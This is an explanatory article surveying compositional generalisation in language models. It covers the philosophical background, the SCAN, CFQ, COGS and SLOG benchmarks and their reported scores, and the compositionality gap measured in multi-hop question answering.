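# Compositional generalisation failures in language models: from the COGS benchmark to multi-hop question answering

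## What compositional generalisation means and how it is tested

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a reader who has seen the phrase "the cake on the table" only as the object of a verb, as in "Noah ate the cake on the table", can easily understand "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase is the subject. The ability also applies to combining facts. Someone who knows that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception* and that he comes from London can say which city the director of *Inception* comes from. A question that requires two or more facts to answer is called a multi-hop question, and each fact is one hop. In this example, Nolan is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question.

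Neural language models have often failed at both tasks. Small models could not interpret familiar phrases in new positions, and large models that could state two facts separately often could not combine them. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about what the tests measure.

### The principle of compositionality

The tests are based on the principle of compositionality, which holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) finds the usual argument for this principle in the work of the logician Gottlob Frege. He wrote around 1914 that people can understand sentences they have never heard because they construct the sense from parts that correspond to words.

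Richard Montague, another logician, gave the principle a precise form in 1970. He treated a grammar as a set of rules that join expressions, and required that each rule have a partner that joins meanings. If $m$ assigns meanings and $F$ is a grammatical rule, there must be a rule $G$ such that

$$m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).$$

Joining two expressions and then looking up the meaning of the result must give the same answer as looking up the two meanings and joining those. Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving mapping a homomorphism. For "Caesar conquered Gaul", $F$ puts the noun phrase in front of the verb phrase, and $G$ checks whether Caesar is among those who conquered Gaul. Likewise, in the cake example, one rule attaches "on the table" to "the cake", and the meaning of the result does not depend on whether the phrase comes before or after the verb. A learner who has that rule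 and the matching rule for meaning therefore needs to learn nothing more to interpret the phrase as a subject.

In the narrow sense, a model generalises compositionally if it learns the mapping from syntax to meaning and applies it to new sentence structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, observe that researchers rarely keep to this sense; they also accept other compositional mappings. The looser sense includes the question about Nolan, because answering it means applying "home city of" to the output of "director of".

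The principle of compositionality alone rules out very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make any assignment of meanings compositional by rewriting the grammar freely. A test therefore has to fix a grammar and a notation for meanings in advance, and both choices can be disputed.

### The systematicity argument

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and passes on a result, and the network learns by adjusting the weights. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind cannot be a network of this kind at the level where thinking happens.

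Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand certain others. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, since they could learn any entry without the rest. The natural explanation is that speakers build both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought follows the same pattern, so mental representations must have parts too.

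Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of their day did not build thoughts from shared parts. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves the girl by switching on one unit for John-as-lover, one for loving and one for the-girl-as-beloved. John-as-lover and John-as-beloved are then separate units, no more related than any other two, so a network could have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system, much as circuits run a program, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only implement them.

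The premise that people who understand some phrases also understand recombinations of their parts is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". The inference from behaviour to inner structure is more contentious, because language models now handle new sentences too. If they do so without any compositional processing, systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence of compositional structure.

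Recent findings suggest that they do have such structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated the internal representations of seven large language models with explicit pairings of an element and its role, such as "clever" and "adjective of the subject". Replacing the representations with these approximations left the models' behaviour largely unchanged. When the researchers moved "clever" to the object's role in a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the doctor had helped the clever lawyer. On this evidence, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the task calls for structure, but ordinary training can produce that structure in a network not designed to have it. Good representations do not guarantee good behaviour, as Moisio and colleagues point out, so behaviour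 has to be tested separately.

Such tests depend on how new the test sentences are. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, graded systematicity by degree of novelty. A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences if every word appeared during training in every position it can occupy. A quasi-systematic network can also handle sentences inside sentences, provided that each word has already appeared in the same position in a simple sentence. A strongly systematic network can handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. Children can do this. For example, a girl at the zoo who asks what an otter is, and hears "this is an otter", may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard the word as a subject.

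Hadley then re-examined an apparent success from 1990, when St. John and McClelland reported that their network assigned the right meaning to 97% of 250 new sentences. Their miniature language had 2,000 sentences, and any given noun or verb filled a given position in 200 of them. A word would be missing from a position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 that the researchers set aside, which would almost never happen with random selection. The network had very probably met every word in every position, so the result was evidence of weak systematicity only. In a fuller review in 1994, which *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) summarises, Hadley concluded that none of the networks he examined was as systematic as people are.

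### How a test works

Current benchmarks incorporate Hadley's point. The designers write a grammar that generates every example, so they know exactly what the training data contains. They leave one kind of combination out of the training data while keeping its parts in, and use the missing combination as an out-of-distribution test. An in-distribution test, on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, shows whether the model learned the task at all. A model that does well on this test but badly on the out-of-distribution one has learned the task but not how to recombine the parts. COGS, for example, is a benchmark for semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a logical form, a formal statement of its meaning. Phrases like "the cake on the table" appear only as objects in its training data but as subjects in its test.

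Most of these experiments use long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) or transformers. Both kinds of network take in a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. They process these numbers in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. An LSTM reads the tokens one at a time and updates a memory as it goes. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes its input tokens in parallel and uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from other positions to each token. Attention alone does not account for word order, so designers usually add positional encodings, which mark each token's position.

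Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can generalise quite differently, so careful studies train each model several times with different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, which in Kim and Linzen's experiments were the initial weights and the order of the examples.

Kim and Linzen trained their models from scratch, using only the benchmark's data. Large language models are pretrained on so much general text that a tester can rarely be sure a combination was missing from it, which undermines this design. For multi-hop questions, testers instead check that a model can answer each sub-question and then pose the whole question. Among questions whose sub-questions the model answers correctly, the compositionality gap is the share it still gets wrong.

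### SCAN: commands and actions

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) revisited the old debate with modern networks, using a benchmark called SCAN. SCAN has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, and split the data in several ways.

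| Split | Training data | Test data | Accuracy, best configuration overall | Accuracy, best configuration on this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, and all commands for other actions | "Turn left" in combination | 90.0% | 90.3% |
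| "Jump" | "Jump" on its own, and all commands for other actions | "Jump" in combination | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The high score on the random split did not require many examples, since accuracy was still about 93% with only 4% of the commands in training. On the length split, Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce outputs of the correct length to test whether they were simply stopping too early. This raised the best score from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping explains only part of the failure.

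The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative because the two splits have the same design. The action LTURN occurs throughout the training data, including in the output for "walk left", so the network sees how it combines with other actions. JUMP occurs only as the output for the one-word command. The network's internal representations reflect this difference, as it did not group "jump" with the other verbs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its nearest neighbour scored 0.15.

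Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules such as "to do *x* twice, do *x* and then do *x* again". They also conceded that seeing "jump" only on its own gives a learner little reason to think that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. When they added combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3% with 8 added commands and 88.4% with 32. A system that had the rule would not have needed these examples, but a few dozen of them repaired most of a near-total failure, so the failure is hard to attribute to the network alone.

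*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two further studies. Loula and colleagues criticised the original splits and devised new ones that rearrange familiar words into phrases such as "jump around right". They again found that the networks did not learn compositionally. Dessì and Baroni replaced the recurrent networks with convolutional ones, which process neighbouring words together. Scores improved, but they found no sign that the model had fully mastered any rule.

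The "jump" split tests lexical generalisation, in which the model must handle a known word in a known structure where that word never appeared in training. The cake example requires structural generalisation, in which the model must combine familiar structures in a new way.

### CFQ: measuring how new a combination is

SCAN's splits are based on intuitions about what should be hard. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced these intuitions with a measurement and built a larger benchmark around it, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ contains 239,357 English questions, each paired with a formal query to the Freebase knowledge base.

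The method behind CFQ separates atoms, the basic elements, from compounds, the ways in which those elements combine. In the paper's example, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". The test questions combine the same atoms into different compounds. In CFQ, the atoms are the 443 rules that generate the data, and the compounds are patterns of rules applied together. A good split keeps the atoms equally common in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible.

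To put numbers on this, let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test data. The overlap between the two is

$$C_\alpha = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus this overlap. For atoms Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, which makes the presence of a compound in training matter much more than its frequency. A compound that makes up a hundredth of the training data enters the sum with a factor of about 0.63, one that makes up a ten-thousandth with about 0.40, and one that never occurs with 0.

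An algorithm then sorted the questions into training and test sets with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. Transformers' average accuracy fell from 98.5% on a random split to 17.9% on these sets, and LSTMs' fell from 97.4% to 14.9%, even with about 96,000 training examples. The models' most common error was leaving out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?". Across splits of varying difficulty, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11 to 22%. Re-splitting SCAN by the same method cut transformers' accuracy from 100% to 1.1%.

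*-CFQ* (2020) reports that Furrer and colleagues found the same pattern in architectures designed for compositional generalisation, and that pretraining did not overcome it. But compound divergence predicts accuracy well without fully explaining it. The three hardest CFQ splits all have a divergence between 0.69 and 0.71, yet models scored 29 to 37% on one of them, which means that they averaged below 15% on the other two. Moisio and colleagues also note that the measure uses inputs alone or outputs alone, never the mapping between them. They see a contradiction between the claim that divergence explains the difficulty and their own finding that more diverse training data helps.

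### Three explanations

Researchers explain failures like these in three ways. Some blame the architecture, arguing that transformers and LSTMs lack a built-in bias towards structure and learn to imitate rules without acquiring them. Others blame the tests, arguing that they require an interpretation the training data does not determine, or that models lose marks over incidental features of the notation. A third group, which includes Moisio and colleagues, blames the training data. They argue that small benchmarks contain too few different ways of building each kind of phrase, and that an ordinary transformer generalises to new structures when its training data includes more of them.

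## The COGS benchmark: design and results

Kim and Linzen built COGS because SCAN covers too little of English grammar. A sequence of actions such as LTURN JUMP cannot express who did what to whom, so SCAN cannot test whether a model trained on a noun only as a subject can also interpret it correctly as an object. CFQ's hard splits maximise a statistical difference between training and test data that need not match any linguistic distinction. In COGS, each gap between training and test is a specific grammatical combination absent from the training data.

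### From a sentence to its logical form

For the sentence "A girl cleaned the box", the correct logical form is:

`*box(x_4) ; girl(x_1) AND clean.agent(x_2, x_1) AND clean.theme(x_2, x_4)`

Each `x` is a variable that stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word in the sentence, counting from 0. "A" is word 0, so the girl is `x_1`, the cleaning is `x_2` and the box is `x_4`. Articles have no variables, so the numbers 0 and 3 do not appear.

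| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `girl(x_1)` | `x_1` is a girl |
| `clean.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `x_2` is an event of cleaning, and `x_1` is its agent, the one who cleans |
| `clean.theme(x_2, x_4)` | `x_4` is the theme of that event, the thing that the cleaning affects |
| `*box(x_4)` | `x_4` is the box; the asterisk stands for "the" |

Statements with an asterisk come first, each followed by a semicolon. AND joins the remaining statements in the order of their variable numbers. Proper names need no variable, so the logical form of "Emma ate the cake" contains `eat.agent(x_1, Emma)`.

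A phrase such as "beside the table" adds a statement with the label `nmod`, for "noun modifier". Here is "the cake beside the table" as an object and as a subject:

- "Emma ate the cake beside the table": `*cake(x_3) ; *table(x_6) ; eat.agent(x_1, Emma) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.beside(x_3, x_6)`
- "The cake beside the table burned": `*cake(x_1) ; *table(x_4) ; cake.nmod.beside(x_1, x_4) AND burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`

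The variables for the cake and the table have different numbers in the two sentences because the phrase is in a different place. If such phrases appear only as objects in training, a model never has to produce a modifier statement with a number as low as 1. Kim and Linzen numbered variables by position so that models would not have to choose arbitrary names as sentences grew longer. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue that such details, which carry no meaning, strongly affect the scores.

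### Building the data

Kim and Linzen generated their sentences with a probabilistic grammar, a set of sentence-building rules that each have a probability. A program applies the rules at random until only words remain. Most sentence patterns have a probability of roughly 5%, and the vocabulary consists of 403 common nouns, 100 proper nouns and 113 verbs. This is a small fragment of English, although its sentence types account for 70–80% of the sentences in five English corpora. The rules that produce a sentence also determine its logical form, so each sentence has exactly one correct answer.

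The program produced 30,000 distinct sentences. Kim and Linzen set aside 3,000 for checking progress during training and 3,000 for the in-distribution test, which left 24,000 for training. They added 140 single words with their meanings (80 verbs and 60 nouns) and 15 exposure examples, bringing the training set to 24,155 items.

An exposure example is the one training item that introduces a word on which a test case depends. For instance, a model sees "hedgehog" as a subject in a single training sentence and then has to interpret it as an object in the test. Kim and Linzen based this limit of one example on evidence that people can learn a word's meaning from one encounter. They also cite an experiment in which children of nearly three could put an invented verb into the passive after hearing it eight times in the active. Because this evidence on constructions involved more than one exposure,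 Kim and Linzen also made a version of the training set with 100 exposure examples for each such word.

The test has 21 cases in five groups. Each case has 1,000 sentences, and the sentences come from separate grammars. A model is trained once and then tested on all 21 cases.

| Group | Cases | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new grammatical role | 9 | "A hedgehog ate the cake." | "The baby liked the hedgehog." |
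| Modified phrase in a new grammatical role | 1 | "Noah ate the cake on the plate." | "The cake on the table burned." |
| Deeper nesting | 2 | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table." | "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor." |
| Verb in a new construction | 6 | "The crocodile blessed William." | "A muffin was blessed." |
| Noun with a new class of verb | 3 | "The cobra helped a dog." | "The cobra froze." |

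The cobra example is harder than it looks because "The cobra smiled" and "The cobra froze" have the same word order, but the cobra is the agent in the first and the theme in the second. In training the cobra is only ever an agent, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about "freeze" from other sentences.

In the two nesting cases, a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. One case uses prepositional phrases, as in the table, and the other uses clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, and test sentences have between three and twelve.

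### Scores

Kim and Linzen trained three small models from scratch: a transformer, a one-way LSTM (which reads the sentence from left to right) and a two-way LSTM (which also reads it from right to left). They ran each model with five random seeds and counted an output as correct only if it matched the expected logical form exactly. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. The last two columns are averages of the scores Kim and Linzen report for individual cases.

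| Model | Parameters | In-distribution test | Generalisation set | 18 lexical cases | 3 structural cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.5 million | 96% | 35% (±6) | 41% | 0% |
| One-way LSTM | 11 million | 99% | 32% (±6) | 37% | 1% |
| Two-way LSTM | 10 million | 99% | 16% (±8) | 19% | 0% |

All three models had high in-distribution accuracy, so they had learned the task, but they lost most of that accuracy on the new combinations. Runs that differed only in their random seed performed almost equally well on familiar combinations, but their accuracy varied widely on most of the new ones.

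Exact matching gives no credit for near misses, which some models produced far more often than others. In *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk on this work, Kim (2022) counted outputs that had the right structure but one wrong word, such as `director(x_1)` in place of `frog(x_1)` for "A frog burned Sophia". These made up 56% of the outputs of the two-way LSTM (the lowest-scoring model), 43% of the one-way LSTM's and 17% of the transformer's. About 12% of the transformer's mistakes were not valid logical forms, often because the final bracket was missing, compared with 0.5% of the LSTMs' mistakes.

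### Lexical and structural cases

Of the 21 cases, 18 are lexical, since they put a known word into a known structure. The three structural cases are the subject-modifier test and the two kinds of nesting. Every model scored 0% on the subject-modifier test and on nested clauses. The best score on nested prepositional phrases was 2%, by the one-way LSTM.

Lexical scores ranged from 0% to nearly 100%. The transformer scored 99% on turning active verbs into passives and 87% on common nouns that moved from object to subject. It scored 0% on proper names as subjects, proper names as objects, and verbs as infinitives, so zero scores were not limited to structural cases. In all three of these lexical cases, the tested word appears in the training data only in isolation.

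Some of the variation among lexical cases seems to have little to do with composition. The transformer scored 87% when common nouns moved from object to subject but only 45% when proper names did, even though a name has the simpler logical form. Kim and Linzen had no firm explanation, but suspected that common nouns did better because they appear more often in the data. They also suggested that the score on passives was high because the logical form of "The book was seen" is identical to the beginning of the one for "The book was seen by Emma", so each kind of sentence gives the model practice with the other.

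Increasing the number of exposure examples from one to 100 per word raised the transformer's overall score from 35% to 63%, the one-way LSTM's from 32% to 54% and the two-way LSTM's from 16% to 50%. On the three lexical cases where the transformer had scored zero, it now scored 24%, 23% and 89%. But the LSTMs still scored between 0% and 5% on nouns that had appeared in training only in isolation.

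Structural scores stayed between 0% and 2%, but this is little evidence about whether more data could raise them. The enlarged training set had more exposure examples, but structural cases have none because they do not depend on particular words. For example, the set contained more sentences with "hedgehog" but still none with a modified subject.

Increasing the transformer's size without changing the training data did not reliably improve its score either. Kim and Linzen trained one with 45 million parameters, about five times as many as the original, and it scored 20% on average, against 35% for the smaller one. The standard deviation across its five runs was 26 points, so the experiment does not show that the larger size lowered the score.

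Kim's talk describes another difference between lexical and structural scores, which appeared when she and her colleagues trained the models on an auxiliary task before training them on COGS. When the auxiliary task was word-by-word translation, the share of the transformer's outputs with a single wrong word fell from 25.1% to 5.7%, and overall accuracy rose substantially. But no combination of model and auxiliary task raised structural accuracy above 2.4%, even when the task involved labelling how each word combines with its neighbours.

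From the original results, Kim and Linzen concluded that both kinds of network find it harder to compose structures than to place words in them, and that a better score would require a stronger built-in bias towards structure. In a later talk, Kim limited the finding to the models tested, not the architectures in general. Three cases are also a narrow basis for a general distinction. Moisio and colleagues object that most studies of structural generalisation use COGS or its variants, so its peculiarities could affect all of them.

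### Why the models fail on deep nesting

Deeply nested sentences combine more levels of structure, longer outputs, and more variables than the models have ever had to write. "The cat liked that the dog saw the mouse" needs five variables, and a similar sentence with two further levels needs nine. Neural networks have trouble producing labels they did not see in training, so the models might have handled the structure correctly and failed only on the variable labels.

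Kim and Linzen checked this by sorting the errors. Only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong numbering. In 90.3%, the model ended its output too early, and in 3% it produced more than 1,000 tokens, although the longest correct answer has 480. They took this as evidence that the models struggle with longer and deeper sequences, apart from any difficulty with new labels. However, these counts do not fully rule out the labels as a cause, since a model that cannot produce an unfamiliar number might also stop when it needs one.

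Length is harder to rule out. The longest output in the training data has 153 tokens, and the few nested sentences that a model got right all had three levels and outputs of at most 120 tokens. Kim and Linzen compared these results with scores on long sentences from the in-distribution test, whose structures were familiar. When the correct output had more than 95 tokens, the LSTMs scored 68% and the transformer 13%. The LSTMs could often handle long outputs but scored no more than 2% on nested prepositional phrases, which suggests that depth was a problem in itself. The comparison is much weaker evidence for the transformer, which usually failed on long outputs even when the structures were familiar.

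Most human readers could not follow twelve levels of nesting either, but people can understand three to five levels of this sort. At those depths, the one-way LSTM scored 3%, the two-way LSTM 1% and the transformer 0%.

### SLOG: more structural cases

Because 18 of its 21 cases are lexical, a model can score 86% on COGS without solving any structural cases. Wu and colleagues list a 2021 study in which Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised the transformer's overall score from 35% to 81% by changing the training procedure and the positional encodings. Their model scored 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on all three structural ones. A system that Lake and Baroni published in 2023 scored above 99% on the lexical cases and also 0% on the structural ones, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025).

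*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS to make such failures visible. It has 17 structural cases, each with 1,000 test sentences. Three come from COGS, with some changes to the training data, and 14 are new.

Six cases concern the depth of nested clauses, prepositional phrases and centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting or exactly four, and test sentences have three or between five and twelve. Testing three levels helps to separate the effect of depth from that of length, because three is a new depth but shallower than the deepest training sentences.

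Four cases put modified phrases into new roles. The modifier is either a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, such as "that froze" in "the cat that froze". Modified phrases are direct objects in training but subjects or indirect objects in the test, such as "a cat on a table" in "Max gave a fish to a cat on a table".

The remaining seven cases involve questions and relative clauses in which a word appears away from its usual position. In "What did Emma see?", for example, "what" is the object of "see" but comes before it, leaving what linguists call a gap after the verb. Two cases have gaps in a new position, as in "Who did Noah give the cake to?". The other five combine questions with verbs or phrases that appear only in statements in the training data. The hardest of these is a question with its gap in a subordinate clause, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?".

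Li and colleagues also removed two possible sources of unfairness. They added 200 modified phrases that stand alone, such as "the cat on the table", so that models would see modifiers attached to words near the start of the input. Kim and Linzen had acknowledged that their test may be harder than anything a child faces, since a corpus of speech to children contained many standalone phrases and 13 statements with a prepositional phrase in the subject. Li and colleagues also changed the scoring to accept any order of the statements in a model's output and any consistent renaming of the variables. This change in scoring raised the average score of T5, a pretrained transformer, from 23.4% to 40.6%.

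Published figures for the size of the training data differ, partly because several versions exist. The original COGS training set has 24,155 items and the version with 100 exposure examples has 39,500, according to the *Dataset Card for "COGS"* on Hugging Face. SLOG's training set has 32,755 items because Li and colleagues added new sentences to those of COGS. Two papers by Wei (2026), *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, give this figure for the COGS set as well, and describe the SLOG training data as having no relative clauses or questions. Both statements conflict with Li and colleagues' account, in which the added sentences include simple examples of both constructions. Scores can also come from different versions. Wu and colleagues list Kim and Linzen's transformer result as 63%, which is the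 score with 100 exposure examples. The score with the standard set is 35%.

### What the SLOG scores show

Li and colleagues tested a transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained transformers (T5 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and AM-Parser, which has explicit linguistic structure built in. AM-Parser predicts a fragment of meaning for each word and a tree that determines how the fragments fit together. All four models scored above 99% on the in-distribution test. The table gives their average accuracy over five seeds on some of the structural cases.

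| Case | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested prepositional phrases, 3 levels | 98.7% | 93.1% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Nested prepositional phrases, 5–12 levels | 13.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Centre embedding, 3 levels | 0% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Centre embedding, 5–12 levels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Relative clause in the subject | 0% | 0.2% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
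| Relative clause with an indirect-object gap | 4.7% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 16.0% | 98.5% | 8.6% | 29.4% |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 42.4% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 41.4% |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 4.9% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| All 17 cases | 27.1% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% |

The depth results show that length and depth both matter, which COGS had left unclear. No transformer produced a correct answer for a deeper sentence whose logical form was longer than 229 tokens, the longest in training. Among deeper sentences within that length, accuracy on prepositional phrases ranged from 29.3% for the transformer trained from scratch to 46.0% for LLaMA, and accuracy on centre embedding was 0% for all three transformers. The transformer trained from scratch also scored 0% on centre embedding with three levels, even though it had been trained on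 sentences with both fewer and more levels.

The results for modified phrases show that a new grammatical role is not always an obstacle. Li and colleagues broke the scores down by the type of sentence in which the phrase "a cat on the mat" appears:

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A fish was given to a cat on the mat." | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
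| "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat." | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100% |
| "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish." | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| Modified phrase as subject, as in "A cat on a mat ate a fish." | 0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

In the two hardest sentences, another noun, "mat", stands between the verb and a noun that belongs with it. The transformers tended to connect the verb to the nearest noun, so they often parsed "A cat on the mat froze" as if the mat froze. In "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat", no noun intervenes, and the most common mistake was to attach "on the mat" to "fish" instead of "cat". Li and colleagues compare this to a rule that attaches the modifier to the noun right after the verb. The models had thus learned a pattern that fits every full sentence with a modifier in the training data, where the modified noun is always a direct object, but fails on the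 test.

On questions, the models wrongly favoured patterns that were frequent in training. T5 answered 98.5% of questions like "What did Emma give to the cat?" correctly, but almost none like "Who did Noah give the cake to?". In training, it had seen question words stand for the thing given but never for the recipient. It treated the question word as the thing given in 94.6% of the second kind of question.

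Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data for T5 and LLaMA may have included many of the withheld structures, so the models' successes are hard to interpret. Deep centre embedding is the exception because it is very rare in ordinary text, and both models did no better on it than the transformer trained from scratch.

Because of AM-Parser's built-in structure, depth had almost no effect on its accuracy, but it did poorly on some kinds of question. It scored 0% on questions about part of another clause, because the version that Li and colleagues used cannot build the trees with crossing branches that these questions require. On questions about direct and indirect objects, its accuracy ranged from 0% to about 80% depending on the seed. These questions need fragments of meaning that are rare in the training data, and the parser often used a more common fragment instead. Later grammar-based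 parsers, including one of Wei's, have overcome some of these limits.

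## The compositionality gap in multi-hop question answering

COGS and SLOG test combinations of words and phrases, while multi-hop questions test combinations of facts that a large model has learned from its training text and stored in its weights.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, describe such tasks as function composition. Let $f$ take a person to their country of birth, and let $g$ take a country to its international calling code. If $x$ is the painter Frida Kahlo, $f(x)$ is Mexico and $g(f(x))$ is 52. To answer "What is the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?", a model has to compute $g(f(x))$. The question never mentions Mexico, the bridge entity, so the model has to supply it. In COGS, by contrast, the sentence contains every word that the logical form needs.

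### Defining the gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, introduced the compositionality gap in work that they first released in October 2022. The gap is a conditional proportion:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with every sub-answer right but the whole answer wrong}}{\text{questions with every sub-answer right}}$$

The table works through the definition with invented numbers, for two models that each answer the same 1,000 two-hop questions.

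| Invented example | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both sub-answers right | 500 | 800 |
| Both sub-answers right, whole answer right | 300 | 480 |
| Both sub-answers right, whole answer wrong | 200 | 320 |
| **Compositionality gap** | **200/500 = 40%** | **320/800 = 40%** |
| A sub-answer wrong, whole answer right | 20 | 20 |
| **Two-hop accuracy** | **320/1,000 = 32%** | **500/1,000 = 50%** |

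The larger model has much higher two-hop accuracy only because it answers more of the single-hop questions correctly. When it answers both single-hop questions correctly, it fails on the two-hop question at exactly the same rate as the smaller model. Each model also gets 20 two-hop questions right without answering both single-hop questions correctly, perhaps by chance. Those answers raise its accuracy but don't affect the gap.

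Some later papers describe the gap more loosely. *Composition Collapse* (2026), for instance, calls it the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, which is a different quantity. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of first sub-questions and 90% of second ones, with independent errors. It then answers both correctly for 81% of the two-hop questions. If it gets all of those two-hop questions right and all the others wrong, its two-hop accuracy is also 81%. Its accuracy is nine points lower on two-hop questions than on single-hop ones, but its compositionality gap is zero.

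### Compositional Celebrities

To measure the gap, Press and colleagues needed questions whose parts a model could probably answer but whose combined answer was probably never stated in its training data. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, joins a fact about a famous person to a fact about something connected with that person. The Kahlo question, for example, joins her nationality to Mexico's calling code. Each fact appears in many texts, but few would mention the two together.

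Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, used a large part of the dataset, consisting of 6,547 questions of 14 types. Each type concerns one attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as its calling code, and the bridge entities are 117 countries. Each type therefore has about 470 questions on average, and all 14 types together require at most 1,638 facts about countries (117 times 14). If the same celebrities recur from type to type, a model that can combine facts needs only about 2,100 of them to answer all 6,547 questions, while a model that had to learn each answer separately would need three times as many.

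Press and colleagues describe the dataset's paired facts as unlikely to have occurred together in pretraining, which is a weaker guarantee than COGS offers. A model may still answer some questions correctly from memory or by a lucky guess, in which case the measured gap understates how often it fails to combine facts.

### Results for GPT-3

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, which vary in size. Larger models answered more single-hop and two-hop questions correctly, but single-hop accuracy rose faster, and the compositionality gap did not shrink. Press and colleagues called this surprising and concluded that more powerful models memorise and recall more facts but do not get correspondingly better at combining them.

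The evidence for this conclusion is that the gap did not fall; the difference in growth rates is not enough by itself. In the invented example, the number of questions with both parts known rises by 300 from the smaller model to the larger, while the number that the model also answers as a whole rises by 180, and the gap stays at 40%. If the latter had risen by 240, knowledge of the parts would still have grown faster, but the gap would have fallen to 32.5%.

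Larger models can be somewhat better at combining facts even when the ratio stays constant, because each model's gap is measured on a different set of questions. A larger model knows more facts, and the additional ones are probably more obscure. Suppose the larger model in the example knows everything the smaller one does. It might correctly answer 350 of the 500 questions whose parts both models know, and 130 of the 300 whose parts only it knows. Its gap would be 30% on the first set and 57% on the second, but still 40% overall. Testing whether size helps a model combine facts would require comparing models on questions whose parts they all know.

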